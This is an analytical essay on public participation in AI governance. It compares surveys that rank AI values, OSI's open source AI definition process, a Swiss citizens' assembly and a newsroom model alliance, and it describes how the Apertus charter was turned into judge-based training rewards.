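The best-known comparison of groups, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 743 people chosen to resemble the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks, such as labelling training data) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

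Participants picked the five values they considered most important from a list of twelve, rated the importance of values in particular situations, and chose between pairs of conflicting values. Among the general public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

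Practitioners rated the values as less important on average than other respondents did, a difference the picks could not show because everyone had to choose five. The practitioner sample had fewer women and fewer Black respondents, two groups that gave higher ratings, but this explains only about 15% of the gap. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal, which explains about 27% of the difference in how they viewed fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not have been typical of the profession.

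All three groups put safety above both autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy above performance and fairness. They disagreed most about fairness and performance. People tended to prefer performance in a system that diagnoses disease or recommends films, and fairness in one that assesses loans or selects advertisements.

More recent results suggest that a person's role matters as well as their profession. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), software developers picked five of eight principles for AI tools that would help with their own work. They most often chose reliability and safety (85%), privacy and security (77%), and transparency (72%). Because everyone picked five, the eight percentages must total 500, which leaves about 64 points for the two least popular principles combined. The practitioners in the 2022 survey, by contrast, had judged systems that a bank or clinic uses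 on other people. Developers may care more about reliability when they have to use a system themselves, and more about fairness when they think about the people it is used on.

Carroll and colleagues also found significant differences between their four countries. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people judged proposed regulations that varied in their aim, who would enforce them and whether they were national or international. They generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation by companies, but the strength of these preferences varied by country and area of use.

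Prominent people in AI may not share the public's priorities either. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared their views with those of Americans who used an interactive platform. Both groups were cautiously optimistic, and the public feared job losses and inequality. Older influencers emphasised democratic development with diverse voices in oversight, but the public paid less attention to this. So the demand for more participation may come more from experts than from the people they want to involve.

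*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared language models' answers to the tasks in the 2022 survey with the published human results. The eight most consistent models picked the same five values as the AI practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five had performance in place of fairness. Across all twelve values, these models' choices had correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's. The models are now old, but a developer who used them instead of paying for a public survey would have got answers closer to those of AI practitioners than to those of the public.

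### From a ranking to a policy for open weights

No published study appears to have asked participants to rank principles specifically for open-weight models. Smith and colleagues collected priorities for open AI in their visioning workshop but did not have participants rank them. The Apertus survey concerned the charter of an open model, but its question was about "an AI chatbot (like ChatGPT)", which a company runs on its own servers. Respondents had no reason to consider that other people could download the model and train it to ignore the charter.

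For now, anyone who wants to base a policy for open-weight models on a ranking has to use one from another context. Suppose a government wants to stop developers from publishing the weights of advanced models, and cites the 2022 finding that people put safety above transparency. The finding gives the government hardly any support, because in that survey a lack of transparency meant that people could not see how a system used by a bank, clinic or other company made its decisions. Respondents did not consider whether outside researchers should be able to inspect a model's weights, or whether such inspection would make the model safer.

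The meaning of "safety" also varies between surveys. Jakesch and colleagues started with "non-maleficence", a common term in ethics guidelines, but replaced it with "safety" because people in trial surveys did not understand it. Their definition included reliable performance and the prevention of psychological harm. The Apertus article on harm also covers discrimination and dangerous misinformation. Someone worried about open weights may be thinking mainly of cyberattacks. If safety ranks first in several surveys, respondents may have had a different meaning in mind each time.

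A small change in the question can seem to reverse the public's view. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people tended to prefer international to national regulation. In the EPFL AI Center survey, 31% wanted the Swiss government to bear the main responsibility for governing AI, compared with 8% for the European Union and 7% for international organisations. The Swiss may hold different views, but a person can also want countries to agree on rules and still expect their own government to enforce them.

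Rankings are also hard to interpret when one article contains several principles. The eleven articles of the Apertus charter have 68 numbered clauses. Under Article 7, on collective decisions, the AI should present information neutrally, but also prefer local solutions and encourage gradual rather than radical change. A respondent who wants neutral information and radical change can give only one answer for the whole article. The low rank of Article 7 therefore doesn't show which of these clauses people cared little about. The articles also overlap. Article 1 already covers the accuracy and harmlessness of answers, the main subjects of Articles 2 and 4.

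How organisers divide the principles can even change which one wins. Suppose they replace openness in the example with nine people by three separate items: open weights, open code and open data. Everyone ranks these together, in that order, where they had ranked openness. With five items, first place is now worth four points. Open weights gets 26 points and safety gets 22, so safety loses the Borda count it had won, although nobody's views have changed. Safety still beats open weights by five votes to four in a direct comparison. Organisers who use average ranks should therefore test whether their result holds when the list is divided differently.

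A low rank also does not mean people reject a principle. "Long-term Orientation and Sustainability" ranked low in the Apertus survey and had the fewest "always" answers, but 86% of respondents still wanted chatbots to follow it always or usually. One developer in *AI Where It Matters* objected to the whole task: "Surely all of them are important but at which stage?" "Resolving Value Conflicts" also ranked low, so a developer who kept only the top-ranked principles would lose the article that explains what to do when the others conflict.

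Rankings of abstract principles are also a poor guide to what people choose in practice. Before the conversations in the PRISM data, participants rated creativity as more important than values, by 69.8 to 54.2. When they later explained why they had preferred a particular answer, they rated values higher, by 67.0 to 62.1. Most of the conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial topic, so the subject may have caused the reversal. Chen and colleagues also found that features not covered in the survey, such as an answer's length and formatting, predicted people's scores at least as well as measurable signs of the qualities it did cover. Participants who said they cared about a quality did tend to favour models that other people thought had it, but a developer could not easily have turned these priorities into instructions for writing an answer.

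*Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gap for whole lists of principles. Participants compared two "constitutions" (sets of written principles for a model) and judged their 20 principles one by one. Factuality was an important reason for preferring one constitution to the other, but it ranked only tenth when participants judged the principles separately. People may take accuracy for granted until they see a constitution that neglects it.

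Rankings also leave out people's reasons, as *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out about the 2022 survey. This matters for open weights because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same principle. Someone who puts "prevent harm" first may want to withhold a model because criminals could misuse it, or to release it because they fear the power of the few companies that would otherwise control it. Even if everyone gave their reasons, a majority's preference would not settle what is right. Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that safety should come before autonomy just because most respondents said so. They suggest developers should instead have to justify decisions that go against widely held priorities.

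A survey to inform release decisions could avoid some of these problems by asking about releases rather than principles. Researchers could describe two versions of the same model, one whose weights anyone can download immediately and one that stays on the company's servers for six months of outside testing. They could vary the model's hacking ability, the length of the delay and who does the testing, and let people reject both versions. The answers would show how much delay people would accept for how much extra safety, and at what level of risk they would oppose release altogether. These answers would still depend on how well respondents understood what downloading the weights makes possible, which few people could judge from a short description.

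## Who takes part and how much they can decide

Organisers can invite people they already know of, put out an open call, or choose people by lottery (sortition). Smith and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the EPFL AI Center each used a different method. The method affects which views come up, but it does not determine how much participants can decide, and even a carefully balanced group may only be able to give advice.

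### Invitation and nomination

Smith and colleagues chose most participants in their visioning workshop for their expertise or experience. A steering committee from several disciplines helped to draw up a list of 88 names, and participants nominated another 12 people through a form. Of these 100, 75 registered. By main affiliation, 41 came from academia, 15 from civil society or non-profit organisations, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. Most lived in the United States, and a few came from Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. A grant covered travel for about a third of the participants.

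Invitation works well for a subject that few people have thought about. A lottery among American adults would have selected hardly anyone who had released a dataset or written a licence. But people tend to nominate people they know, so nominations mostly extend the organisers' own network, and here only 12 of the 100 names came from nominations. Smith and colleagues hoped that the nominations would reduce selection bias, but the effect can only have been slight.

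Academics also had an interest in the outcome, since universities would benefit from several of the workshop's proposals, such as public computing facilities and a duty on companies to open their models to researchers. The proposals may still be good, but a group with 41 people from industry and 11 from academia might have made different ones. The invitation list had no separate category for people who only use AI systems or are only affected by them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not reflect the breadth of the open source and AI ethics communities worldwide, and recommend recruiting more people from low- and middle-income countries.

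### An open call with outreach

Anyone who volunteered for a role in writing the Open Source AI Definition received one. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), volunteers came through public calls on its forum and mailing list, and through outreach by the consultancy Do Big Good to groups that such calls tend to miss. These groups included women, transgender and non-binary people, people of colour, and people from Asia and the global South. More than 50 people took part, and they came from or lived in nearly 30 countries. OSI estimates that over 30% were women, transgender or non-binary, and over 40% were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour.

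The outreach changed who took part, but unevenly. OSI published the names and countries of the 32 members of the four working groups that voted on components. Nine are listed under African countries, six in the OpenCV group and three in the BLOOM group. None was in the Llama 2 or Pythia groups, so the African members took no part in discussing two of the three language models, although their votes counted towards the combined result.

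OSI also estimates that 31% of the volunteers were developers of open source AI, 46% were deployers and 90% were end users, and that nearly all were "subjects", or people affected by such systems. The last figure is weak evidence of broad participation, because almost everyone with text or pictures online is a subject in OSI's sense, including machine-learning engineers at Google. None of the 32 listed affiliations is an organisation of borrowers or artists, whom OSI had given as examples of subjects.

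An open call favours people who already follow the subject and can give their time. Seo-Young Isabelle Hwang of Samsung, a member of the Pythia group, recalled sometimes waking at two in the morning for a video call. OSI records a complaint that its selection of volunteers was biased, but gives no details. Outreach makes such complaints hard to avoid because it deliberately changes the mix of people an open call would produce, and people disagree about which mix is biased.

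### A lottery in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter inviting them to fill in an online survey and, if they wished, to volunteer for four days of meetings. The numbers in the table come from the EPFL AI Center's final report.

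| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share with a university-level education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | Not reported |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| Willing and available for four days | 177 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| Took part | 40 | 22.6% | 37.5% |

The shares in the last column correspond to about 323 graduates among the respondents, 87 among the volunteers and 15 in the assembly. So 27% of the graduates who answered the survey volunteered, compared with 22% of the other respondents. An ordinary lottery among the volunteers would have carried this modest difference into the assembly, seating about 20 graduates on average.

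The organisers instead gave volunteers different chances of selection, so that the group would come as close as possible to all their targets for age, sex, education and political position. When someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way. Of the volunteers with a degree, 17% got a seat, compared with 28% of those without one. Graduates made up a smaller share of the group than of the volunteers, or even of the survey's respondents. That share may well be closer to the population's, because people who ignored the letter were probably less likely to have a degree, but the organisers' report gives no population figure for comparison.

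By far the largest loss of participants came at the start, when about 90% of the people who received a letter did not answer. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. A shop assistant without a degree who volunteers to spend two weekends discussing AI may match other shop assistants on every questionnaire item but be far more interested in AI.

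The correction also worked less well for politics than for education. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), people who placed themselves between 8 and 10 made up 11.2% of the respondents, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly. The share between 0 and 3 rose at every stage, from 25.8% to 27.3% and then 29.7%. These differences are small for a group of this size, since 8.1% was three of the 37 members who answered, and a fourth would have made it 10.8%. The geographic balance was less accurate still, as Jura, one of the smallest cantons, had eight members, one fewer than Vaud, the largest French-speaking canton.

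The organisers describe the members as mainly Swiss nationals, mostly employed, financially stable and regular voters. People without those advantages were probably under-represented. The letters went to people aged 16 and over, but nobody under 18 took part.

### What the assembly did

The members spent their first weekend learning about AI and choosing issues, and their second weekend writing proposals. They heard from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, two members of the national parliament and Olga Baranova of the association CH++. Through group work and votes, they reduced eight clusters of issues to five, set objectives for each and drafted proposals, which they edited together. The organisers count 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit AI systems.

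None of the proposals addresses when a developer should publish a model's weights. The closest is a proposal for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Apertus project as examples of possible recipients. EPFL helped to build Apertus. It also hosted and partly funded the assembly, and an EPFL professor gave the introductory talk, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what an introduction leaves out. In a survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents expressed high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the members might have favoured funding for universities whoever gave the talk. The result would have been easier to interpret if the host had no model of its own.

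After the four days, the members reported a statistically significantly more favourable view of AI on average. This is one reason to treat an assembly's conclusions more as an estimate of what people might think after hearing these speakers and talking to each other than as the public's current opinion.

### Resembling a group and speaking for it

A lottery is meant to produce a group that resembles the population, but it doesn't give the group's members authority to speak for anyone. Residents of Jura did not choose the eight people from Jura, and could not vote them out if they disliked the assembly's proposals. A trade union's president may resemble the members less than a random sample would, but the members elected that person and can elect someone else next time.

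In OSI's process, too, a participant's vote did not necessarily represent a wider group. Rahmat Akintola, who runs the Accra branch of a network for women in machine learning, joined the OpenCV group and later presented the definition at a conference in Dakar. Her branch endorsed the finished text, but she had cast her earlier votes as an individual volunteer, and they did not commit women in machine learning in Ghana to anything. Votes by Meta or Microsoft employees did not necessarily represent their companies either, since some companies had no time to approve an official position.

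Whether participants need to resemble the group they represent or have authority to speak for it depends on the purpose. If organisers want to know how ordinary people would weigh privacy against convenience, resemblance is enough. If a developer wants a community's consent to train a model on recordings of its ceremonies, it needs people the community recognises as entitled to give or refuse that consent, rather than a few members chosen at random.

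A lottery can also easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a simple random draw of 40 people has about a 67% chance of including none of its members (0.99⁴⁰). For a group of 5%, the chance is still about 13%. Some of the people most exposed to a model's mistakes, such as speakers of a minority language, belong to groups of about this size. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups should get them.

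### Four modes of participation

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, compare forms of participation by how much power they hand over. They use a framework by the researcher Fernando Delgado and colleagues, which has four modes:

- **Consult:** organisers ask people for their preferences.
- **Include:** people discuss particular design choices.
- **Collaborate:** people help to create the options.
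- **Own:** people shape the whole design process, including its purpose.

The framework applies these modes separately to a process's goal, what is at stake, who takes part and what form the participation takes. This is useful because a process can give participants more say in one respect than in another. The table applies the modes to the form and the stakes of the processes described so far.

| Process | Form | Stakes | Reason |
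|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys on AI principles | Consult | Consult | Respondents scored or ordered principles that researchers had written |
| EPFL assembly | Collaborate | Consult | Members chose the issues and the wording, but Swiss authorities are free to ignore them |
| Visioning workshop | Collaborate | Consult | Participants wrote the proposals, but nobody had agreed to act on them |
| Open Source AI Definition | Collaborate | Include | Volunteers drafted and voted on parts of a real standard, but OSI set the conditions and decided where to draw the line |

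The definition comes out highest on stakes because participants' work went into a text that OSI then adopted.

Giving participants more control is not always better. Ownership takes far more of people's time than a survey, and a small group of owners can neglect everyone else. A survey of a thousand people can be the right choice when a developer wants to know how common a view is. Consultation becomes a problem when organisers describe it as shared power.

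### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues argue that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. The argument runs as follows:

1. Participation is meaningful to the extent that it gives decision-making power to the people most affected.
2. Existing methods give outsiders little power over foundation models.
3. Developers have few incentives to give them more.
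4. Even a willing developer would struggle, because participation depends on knowledge of a particular setting and a foundation model is supposed to work in all of them.
5. Communities therefore cannot gain much power by trying to influence the foundation model directly.

The evidence for the second step is a review of methods that developers and researchers were using by early 2024. In the most common one, paid workers compare two answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred one. This is purely consultation. In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model misbehave, but the developer decides what to do about the faults they find. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model, then kept those with wide support and dropped contested ones, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first.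 Participants had no say over the model's training data, its uses or whether to release it.

Suresh and colleagues point out that companies answer to shareholders and often deny liability for what others do with their products. A community advisory board can also embarrass a company in public, which gives cautious companies a reason not to set one up.

They illustrate the fourth step with a high-school teacher. She may have little to contribute on whether a language model should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions", but she knows a great deal about what could go wrong if her school put an AI tutor in her classroom. A developer that asks her the general question doesn't learn what she knows about the classroom. Groups that do have specific demands must also compete with a vast number of others for one developer's attention.

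The third and fourth steps support different conclusions. If incentives were the whole problem, a law or a public owner could change them. Suresh and colleagues therefore put more weight on universality, and argue that a university, a government or an open source community would face the same limit if it built such a model. The review alone could not establish this, because it shows only that developers had shared little power by 2024 and had hardly tried to.

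The universality argument is strong for questions about how models should behave, because a good answer in a clinic may be a bad one in a newsroom. It is weaker for the other two questions, what counts as open and whether to release weights. What counts as open does not vary much between settings, and OSI's volunteers managed to take part in defining it. Releasing weights is a single decision with effects everywhere, and people can judge some of its main risks, such as more hacking, without considering a particular workplace. Citizens regularly vote on general questions like these. The main obstacle to participation in release decisions is that developers do not have to give anyone else a say, though that could change.

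### Participation closer to the use

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the foundation model. The lower layer, the "subfloor", covers a domain such as healthcare or journalism. Organisations in that domain would share datasets, adapted models, tests and rules. The upper layer, the "surface", is a single application, such as one hospital's chatbot, where the people affected can help decide what to build and whether to build it.

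One hypothetical case is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and summarises them for the medical record. The software has to understand many accents and dialects, and a clinic testing it alone would have too few recordings of most of them. In the domain layer, patient organisations would pool recordings from their communities and name the risks to check. An organisation in a mainly Black community might contribute African American speech and ask for tests on maternal health. Together, the organisations would then adapt one shared speech model and keep auditing it. In the application layer, patients and staff at each clinic would decide whether they want the software in the examination room and under what conditions patients can opt out.

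This division means that clinics don't each have to repeat the same tests. It also makes the relevant participants easier to identify and gives them a definite question. Suresh and colleagues discuss the proposal's drawbacks. If a transcription error harms a patient, it may be unclear whether the original developer, the patient organisations or the clinic is responsible. A domain group with a very broad remit, such as the whole English language, would centralise power again. People with the least time and money would have to do much of the work.

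Participants in the domain layer also can't decide whether a developer should release a model. Hospitals can agree on how to use a model, and newsrooms can agree on how to license their articles, but a model's effect on computer security falls outside both domains.

### Whether downloadable weights raise the ceiling

A domain group needs a model it can adapt, and a closed model allows only the changes its owner permits. With the weights, patient organisations could train the speech model on their recordings, keep the recordings on their own computers, and stay with a version they have tested. They would not need the developer's agreement, so its lack of incentives would matter less.

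Suresh and colleagues nevertheless argue that centralisation persists in both open and closed models, because only a few well-resourced institutions can train or even run the largest ones. Adapted models also inherit the original's biases and other limitations. A group that fine-tunes an open-weight model did not choose the original training data and usually cannot inspect it. If the developer included very little text in a community's language, the community can add more later, but it starts from a model built mainly for other people.

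Downloadable weights let a group decide more about its own copy of a model, but its influence over the original stays about the same. If the model is fully open, the group can also examine the data and reuse the training methods, though it still needs the computing power to act on what it finds.

Open weights can also reduce a community's power to limit how others use a model. Suppose newspapers agree that their shared model must never write whole articles. A rival can download the same original model and use it to do so. With a closed model, the newspapers could try to persuade the company to forbid the practice for everyone. Downloadable weights mainly benefit people who want to use a model in their own way. They offer much less to people who want to limit what others do with it, including many of those OSI calls subjects.

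### A language model for journalists

*Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (Tseng, Young and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from journalism that shows what ownership might involve. The researchers worked with a senior product manager at a national news organisation and interviewed 20 people, including reporters, editors, labour organisers and executives. They had planned to build a working model, but decided they first needed to understand what would make newsrooms cooperate.

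In the second half of each hour-long interview, the researchers showed the participant an invitation to join the "Newsroom Tooling Alliance" and a one-page proposal. They explained that the alliance did not exist and encouraged participants to criticise it. This gave participants something concrete to object to, and the researchers revised the design in response.

In the revised design, news organisations would contribute articles and other material to a common pool, and each could hold back anything it chose, such as reporters' notes. The alliance's data scientists would fine-tune the most transparent open source language model available, or experiment with building a new one. Members would vote on the model's uses and check its output. If they approved automatic match reports, for example, they would check that the scores were right and that the reports described women and men athletes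 in equally empowering terms. Members would pay for use at cost and share any revenue according to the amount and quality of the data they contributed.

This would be ownership as defined in the four modes, and downloadable weights would make it much easier. Some newsrooms already forbade staff to share information with commercial models because they feared their copyrighted work would end up in the training data. Running a model on the alliance's own computers would remove that worry. The best open-weight models are now only months behind those of the big companies, which partly answers some interviewees' doubts that any alternative could match them.

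The harder problems were conflicts between members. Interviewees asked whether each organisation should have one vote or large ones should have more, and where freelancers would fit in. Large publishers could sell their archives to OpenAI, and one interviewee expected commercial pressure to push newsrooms towards whoever paid most. A newsroom's managers might also join on terms that undercut its union. One participant warned, "You could potentially organize workers against each other". The final design addresses some of these problems by letting members make deals with other companies and by consulting workers' representatives separately from managers, but it leaves the voting rules to the founding members.

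The right to withdraw data would also be hard to honour fully. The alliance could trace a newspaper's articles and delete them from the pool, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them would mean retraining it.

Tseng and colleagues tested an idea rather than a working system, and many of their interviewees held leadership positions. They did not interview readers or the people journalists write about. An alliance could therefore belong entirely to its members and still leave out most of the people its model affects.

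Members of the same team returned to the subject at a workshop with about 40 people in April 2026. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), the workshop summary from the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, describes shared tools as more practical for now than models owned by newsrooms. One example was LibreChat, an open source chat interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive. Newsroom-owned models might become viable later if organisations grow stronger.

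Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told the workshop that the union had secured terms on AI in 67 collective agreements. Some of them limit AI to assisting journalists rather than generating original work. These agreements bind employers whether the model is open or closed, and they cover people who cannot train a model themselves. They give journalists more power over AI than the alliance has given them so far, without requiring access to model weights.

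### What companies do when they involve stakeholders

The processes above were unusual efforts by researchers and non-profit organisations. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, examined ordinary commercial practice and compared it with official advice. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, and left out advice from companies. The documents gave five main reasons for involving stakeholders:

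| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision-making power | 26 |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 |
| Anticipating risks | 22 |
| Increasing public understanding and trust | 16 |
| Enabling public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 |

The researchers surveyed 130 people who work on AI, most recruited through the survey site Prolific, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. They asked each survey participant about one system that person had worked on, so that people would report what they did rather than what they believed in.

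The most common motives were commercial. Among respondents, 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. Companies mostly involved typical users (58%) and outside experts in the field (23%). The gap between who was thought to be affected and who was involved was widest for people who would never use the system. Although 32% of respondents thought their system affected non-users, only 11% involved them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%.

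Timing also limited participants' influence. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. Eight saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders wanted and their own company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

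Kallina and colleagues also tested whether companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than the percentages, because only about five respondents had involved the public and about 14 had involved affected non-users, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The interviewees were mostly men in the United Kingdom. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the sample probably leaned towards people who already cared about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse.

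The survey did not separate developers of open-weight models from other developers. The gap may well be wider for open-weight developers, because they often do not know who uses their models. Kallina and colleagues list a related open research question about how to involve people affected by a system when its supplier has no contact with them, or when nobody yet knows how it will be used.

### Participation-washing and the replies to it

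Critics use the term "participation-washing" for processes that make a decision look shared while the organiser keeps control of it. Suresh and colleagues draw on work by the sociologist Mona Sloane and others, who distinguish three things called participation. People may supply work, for example when a company trains a model on their data without consent or payment. They may be consulted once, as in a focus group. Or they may have a lasting relationship in which they help decide whether the system should exist. Participation-washing means presenting supplied work or a one-off consultation as if it were this lasting relationship.

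Participants in the visioning workshop shared this worry and called for governance that goes beyond "tokenistic consultation". Their own workshop was not tied to any decision, but Smith and colleagues did not claim otherwise, so it was not participation-washing. OSI is more open to the charge, because it described co-design as sharing power and then decided for itself where to draw the line on training data. In its favour, OSI published the votes and listed the complaints about the process in its own account.

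More exact names for the different kinds of participation would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though they would not give participants more power to decide. Kallina and colleagues suggest reserving "participatory development" for processes that involve affected non-users and communities at risk. They would use "expert involvement" for consulting specialists who do not represent those communities, "public participation" for involving civil society in development or rule-making, and "public oversight" for public audits and other scrutiny. By these definitions, the Columbia meetings were mostly expert involvement and the EPFL assembly was public participation.

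Kallina and colleagues also want the law to change companies' incentives. It could require developers to report, at the start of a project, how they chose the system's purpose together with the people affected. This addresses the timing problem, but unless a regulator could reject reports, companies that had already decided on the purpose might just produce paperwork.

Suresh and colleagues place more hope in community-run organisations. They accept that a powerful company could co-opt a domain group too, but think the group would at least give campaigners a more effective target. They insist that people must be able to refuse a foundation model altogether. A clinic's patients and staff can refuse one for their own clinic, whether the model is open or closed, but they cannot stop anyone else from using published weights. A right to refuse the release itself would therefore have to apply before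 the developer uploads the files. None of the processes described so far gave participants that right.

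## From agreed principles to model training, licences and release

Developers can act on an agreed principle when they choose a model's data, train it, write its licence or decide whether to publish its weights. Each time, someone has to turn a phrase such as "prevent harm" into something specific enough for a computer, a lawyer or a release team to use. Apertus's developers published enough detail for readers to trace most of the steps from one set of principles to a trained model.

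### Writing the charter

The Swiss AI Initiative based its charter on what it saw as Switzerland's constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Some clauses clearly reflect these values. Under clause 3.7, for example, the AI should avoid taking sides too soon so that it can act as an intermediary. The developers numbered every clause so that another AI model could refer to them when judging answers.

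They surveyed Swiss residents only once they had a full text, and described no changes to the articles as a result.

### Turning the charter into a score

After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers usually train it further with preference alignment, which makes highly rated answers more likely. For Apertus 1.0, the developers first used an AI classifier to label training questions as controversial if the answer depended on a person's ideological commitments. In a test on 800 questions, the classifier matched human labels 73% of the time, and the human volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the questions.

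The developers used the charter to score answers only to the 72,698 controversial questions, about 16% of the total. For the other 380,537, they used a ready-made reward model, which other researchers had trained on 26 million pairs of answers to predict which answer in a pair people would prefer. Most questions with a single correct answer were in this larger group. So although survey respondents ranked "Knowledge and Reasoning Standards" first, the charter was not used directly to reward correct answers to most factual questions.

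For the controversial questions, the judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received the full charter, a question and an answer, with an instruction to reply with only a rating of the answer from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The developers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gave a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score would be 7.1.

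Although the clauses are numbered, nobody can see which one lowered a score, because the judge gave no explanation. The developers tested the judge by having the same Qwen model make a good answer worse in steps, then checking whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect when an answer gets worse, but not that Swiss residents would agree with how it applies "neutrality".

### From scores to training

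The developers did not train on the raw scores. For each question, they generated ten reference answers with Apertus itself, as it was before this stage, and had the judge score them too. The reward for any other answer was its percentile among those ten:

reward = number of reference answers that score the same or lower ÷ 10

Suppose the ten reference answers score 3.1, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 5.5, 6.0, 6.3, 6.8, 7.4 and 8.1. A new answer that scores 6.5 scores at least as high as seven of them, so its reward is 0.7. Answers that score 8.2 and 9 both get a reward of 1.0.

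The reward therefore measures improvement over the model's usual answers. If all ten reference answers were terrible and scored below 2, an answer that scored 2.1 would still earn the maximum reward. This is useful for training because it gives the model a way to improve on every question, but a high average reward would not be evidence that the model follows the charter.

The training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, then sets a target for how much more or less likely each answer should become. If R is the reward and β is a constant that limits how far the model may move, the target is:

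new probability ÷ old probability = exp(R/β) ÷ Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Z keeps the probabilities consistent, since making some answers more likely has to make others less likely. The developers adjusted β for the length of each answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, the formula gives these targets:

| Reward | Target change in probability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 times as likely |
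| 0.9 | 1.2 times as likely |
| 0.8 | 0.04 times as likely |
| 0.7 | 0.0015 times as likely |

The answer that beat seven of the ten references should almost disappear. Training in small steps probably falls far short of these targets, but the targets show that the method favours only answers near the top. Small differences in how the judge rates the best answers therefore matter a lot. The developers also had the judge compare the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, which had proved slightly more accurate than scoring them one at a time.

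### What happened to the survey ranking

The published instruction to the judge contains no importance weights and does not reflect how the surveyed residents ranked the articles. It refers only to "the above principles", and the judge receives all the clauses as one text.

Clause 1.2 of the charter puts factual correctness above style, and clause 4.2 puts human safety above abstract considerations, but the drafters chose these priorities before the survey. To use the public's ranking, the developers could have asked the judge for a separate score on each article and given higher-ranked articles more weight. They would still have had to choose the size of the weights, but outsiders could then have traced the survey's effect on training.

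In the slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag, one of the project's leaders, acknowledges that the developers train Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback" and that the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave. The same slides criticise other developers for having a few people write their models' behaviour behind closed doors. A small group wrote the Apertus charter too, but it published the text and the judge's instruction, so critics can at least see what it decided.

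### Apertus 1.5 and the promised revision

In 2025 the developers announced plans to open the charter to institutions, communities and other stakeholders for "further refinement through a democratized process". There is no sign that this had happened when they released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The official announcement from the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026) does not mention a consultation on the charter. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter, but does not mention a public revision. The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), still cites the 2025 report as the charter's source.

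Users did influence the new version through their complaints about Apertus 1.0. Many said it became repetitive in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The developers had no test for this fault, so they added one. Such reports help developers find faults, but do not lead them to reconsider which values the model should follow.

The developers also changed how they used the charter. In the last stage of training:

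1. The model answers a question.
2. A judge model, which has the charter, writes feedback on how the answer could follow it more closely.
3. A second copy of the model sees the question together with the feedback, and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer should be.
4. Training moves the first copy towards those probabilities, although it sees only the question.

Written feedback gives the model more information than a number does. The stage was short, using 8,354 questions about safety and two hours of computing. The developers also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers instead of using an outside judge. This version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but it lost about 3% on mathematics, so they chose the outside judge. In doing so, they decided how much the charter should matter compared with other abilities, and the survey had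 not asked residents about such trade-offs.

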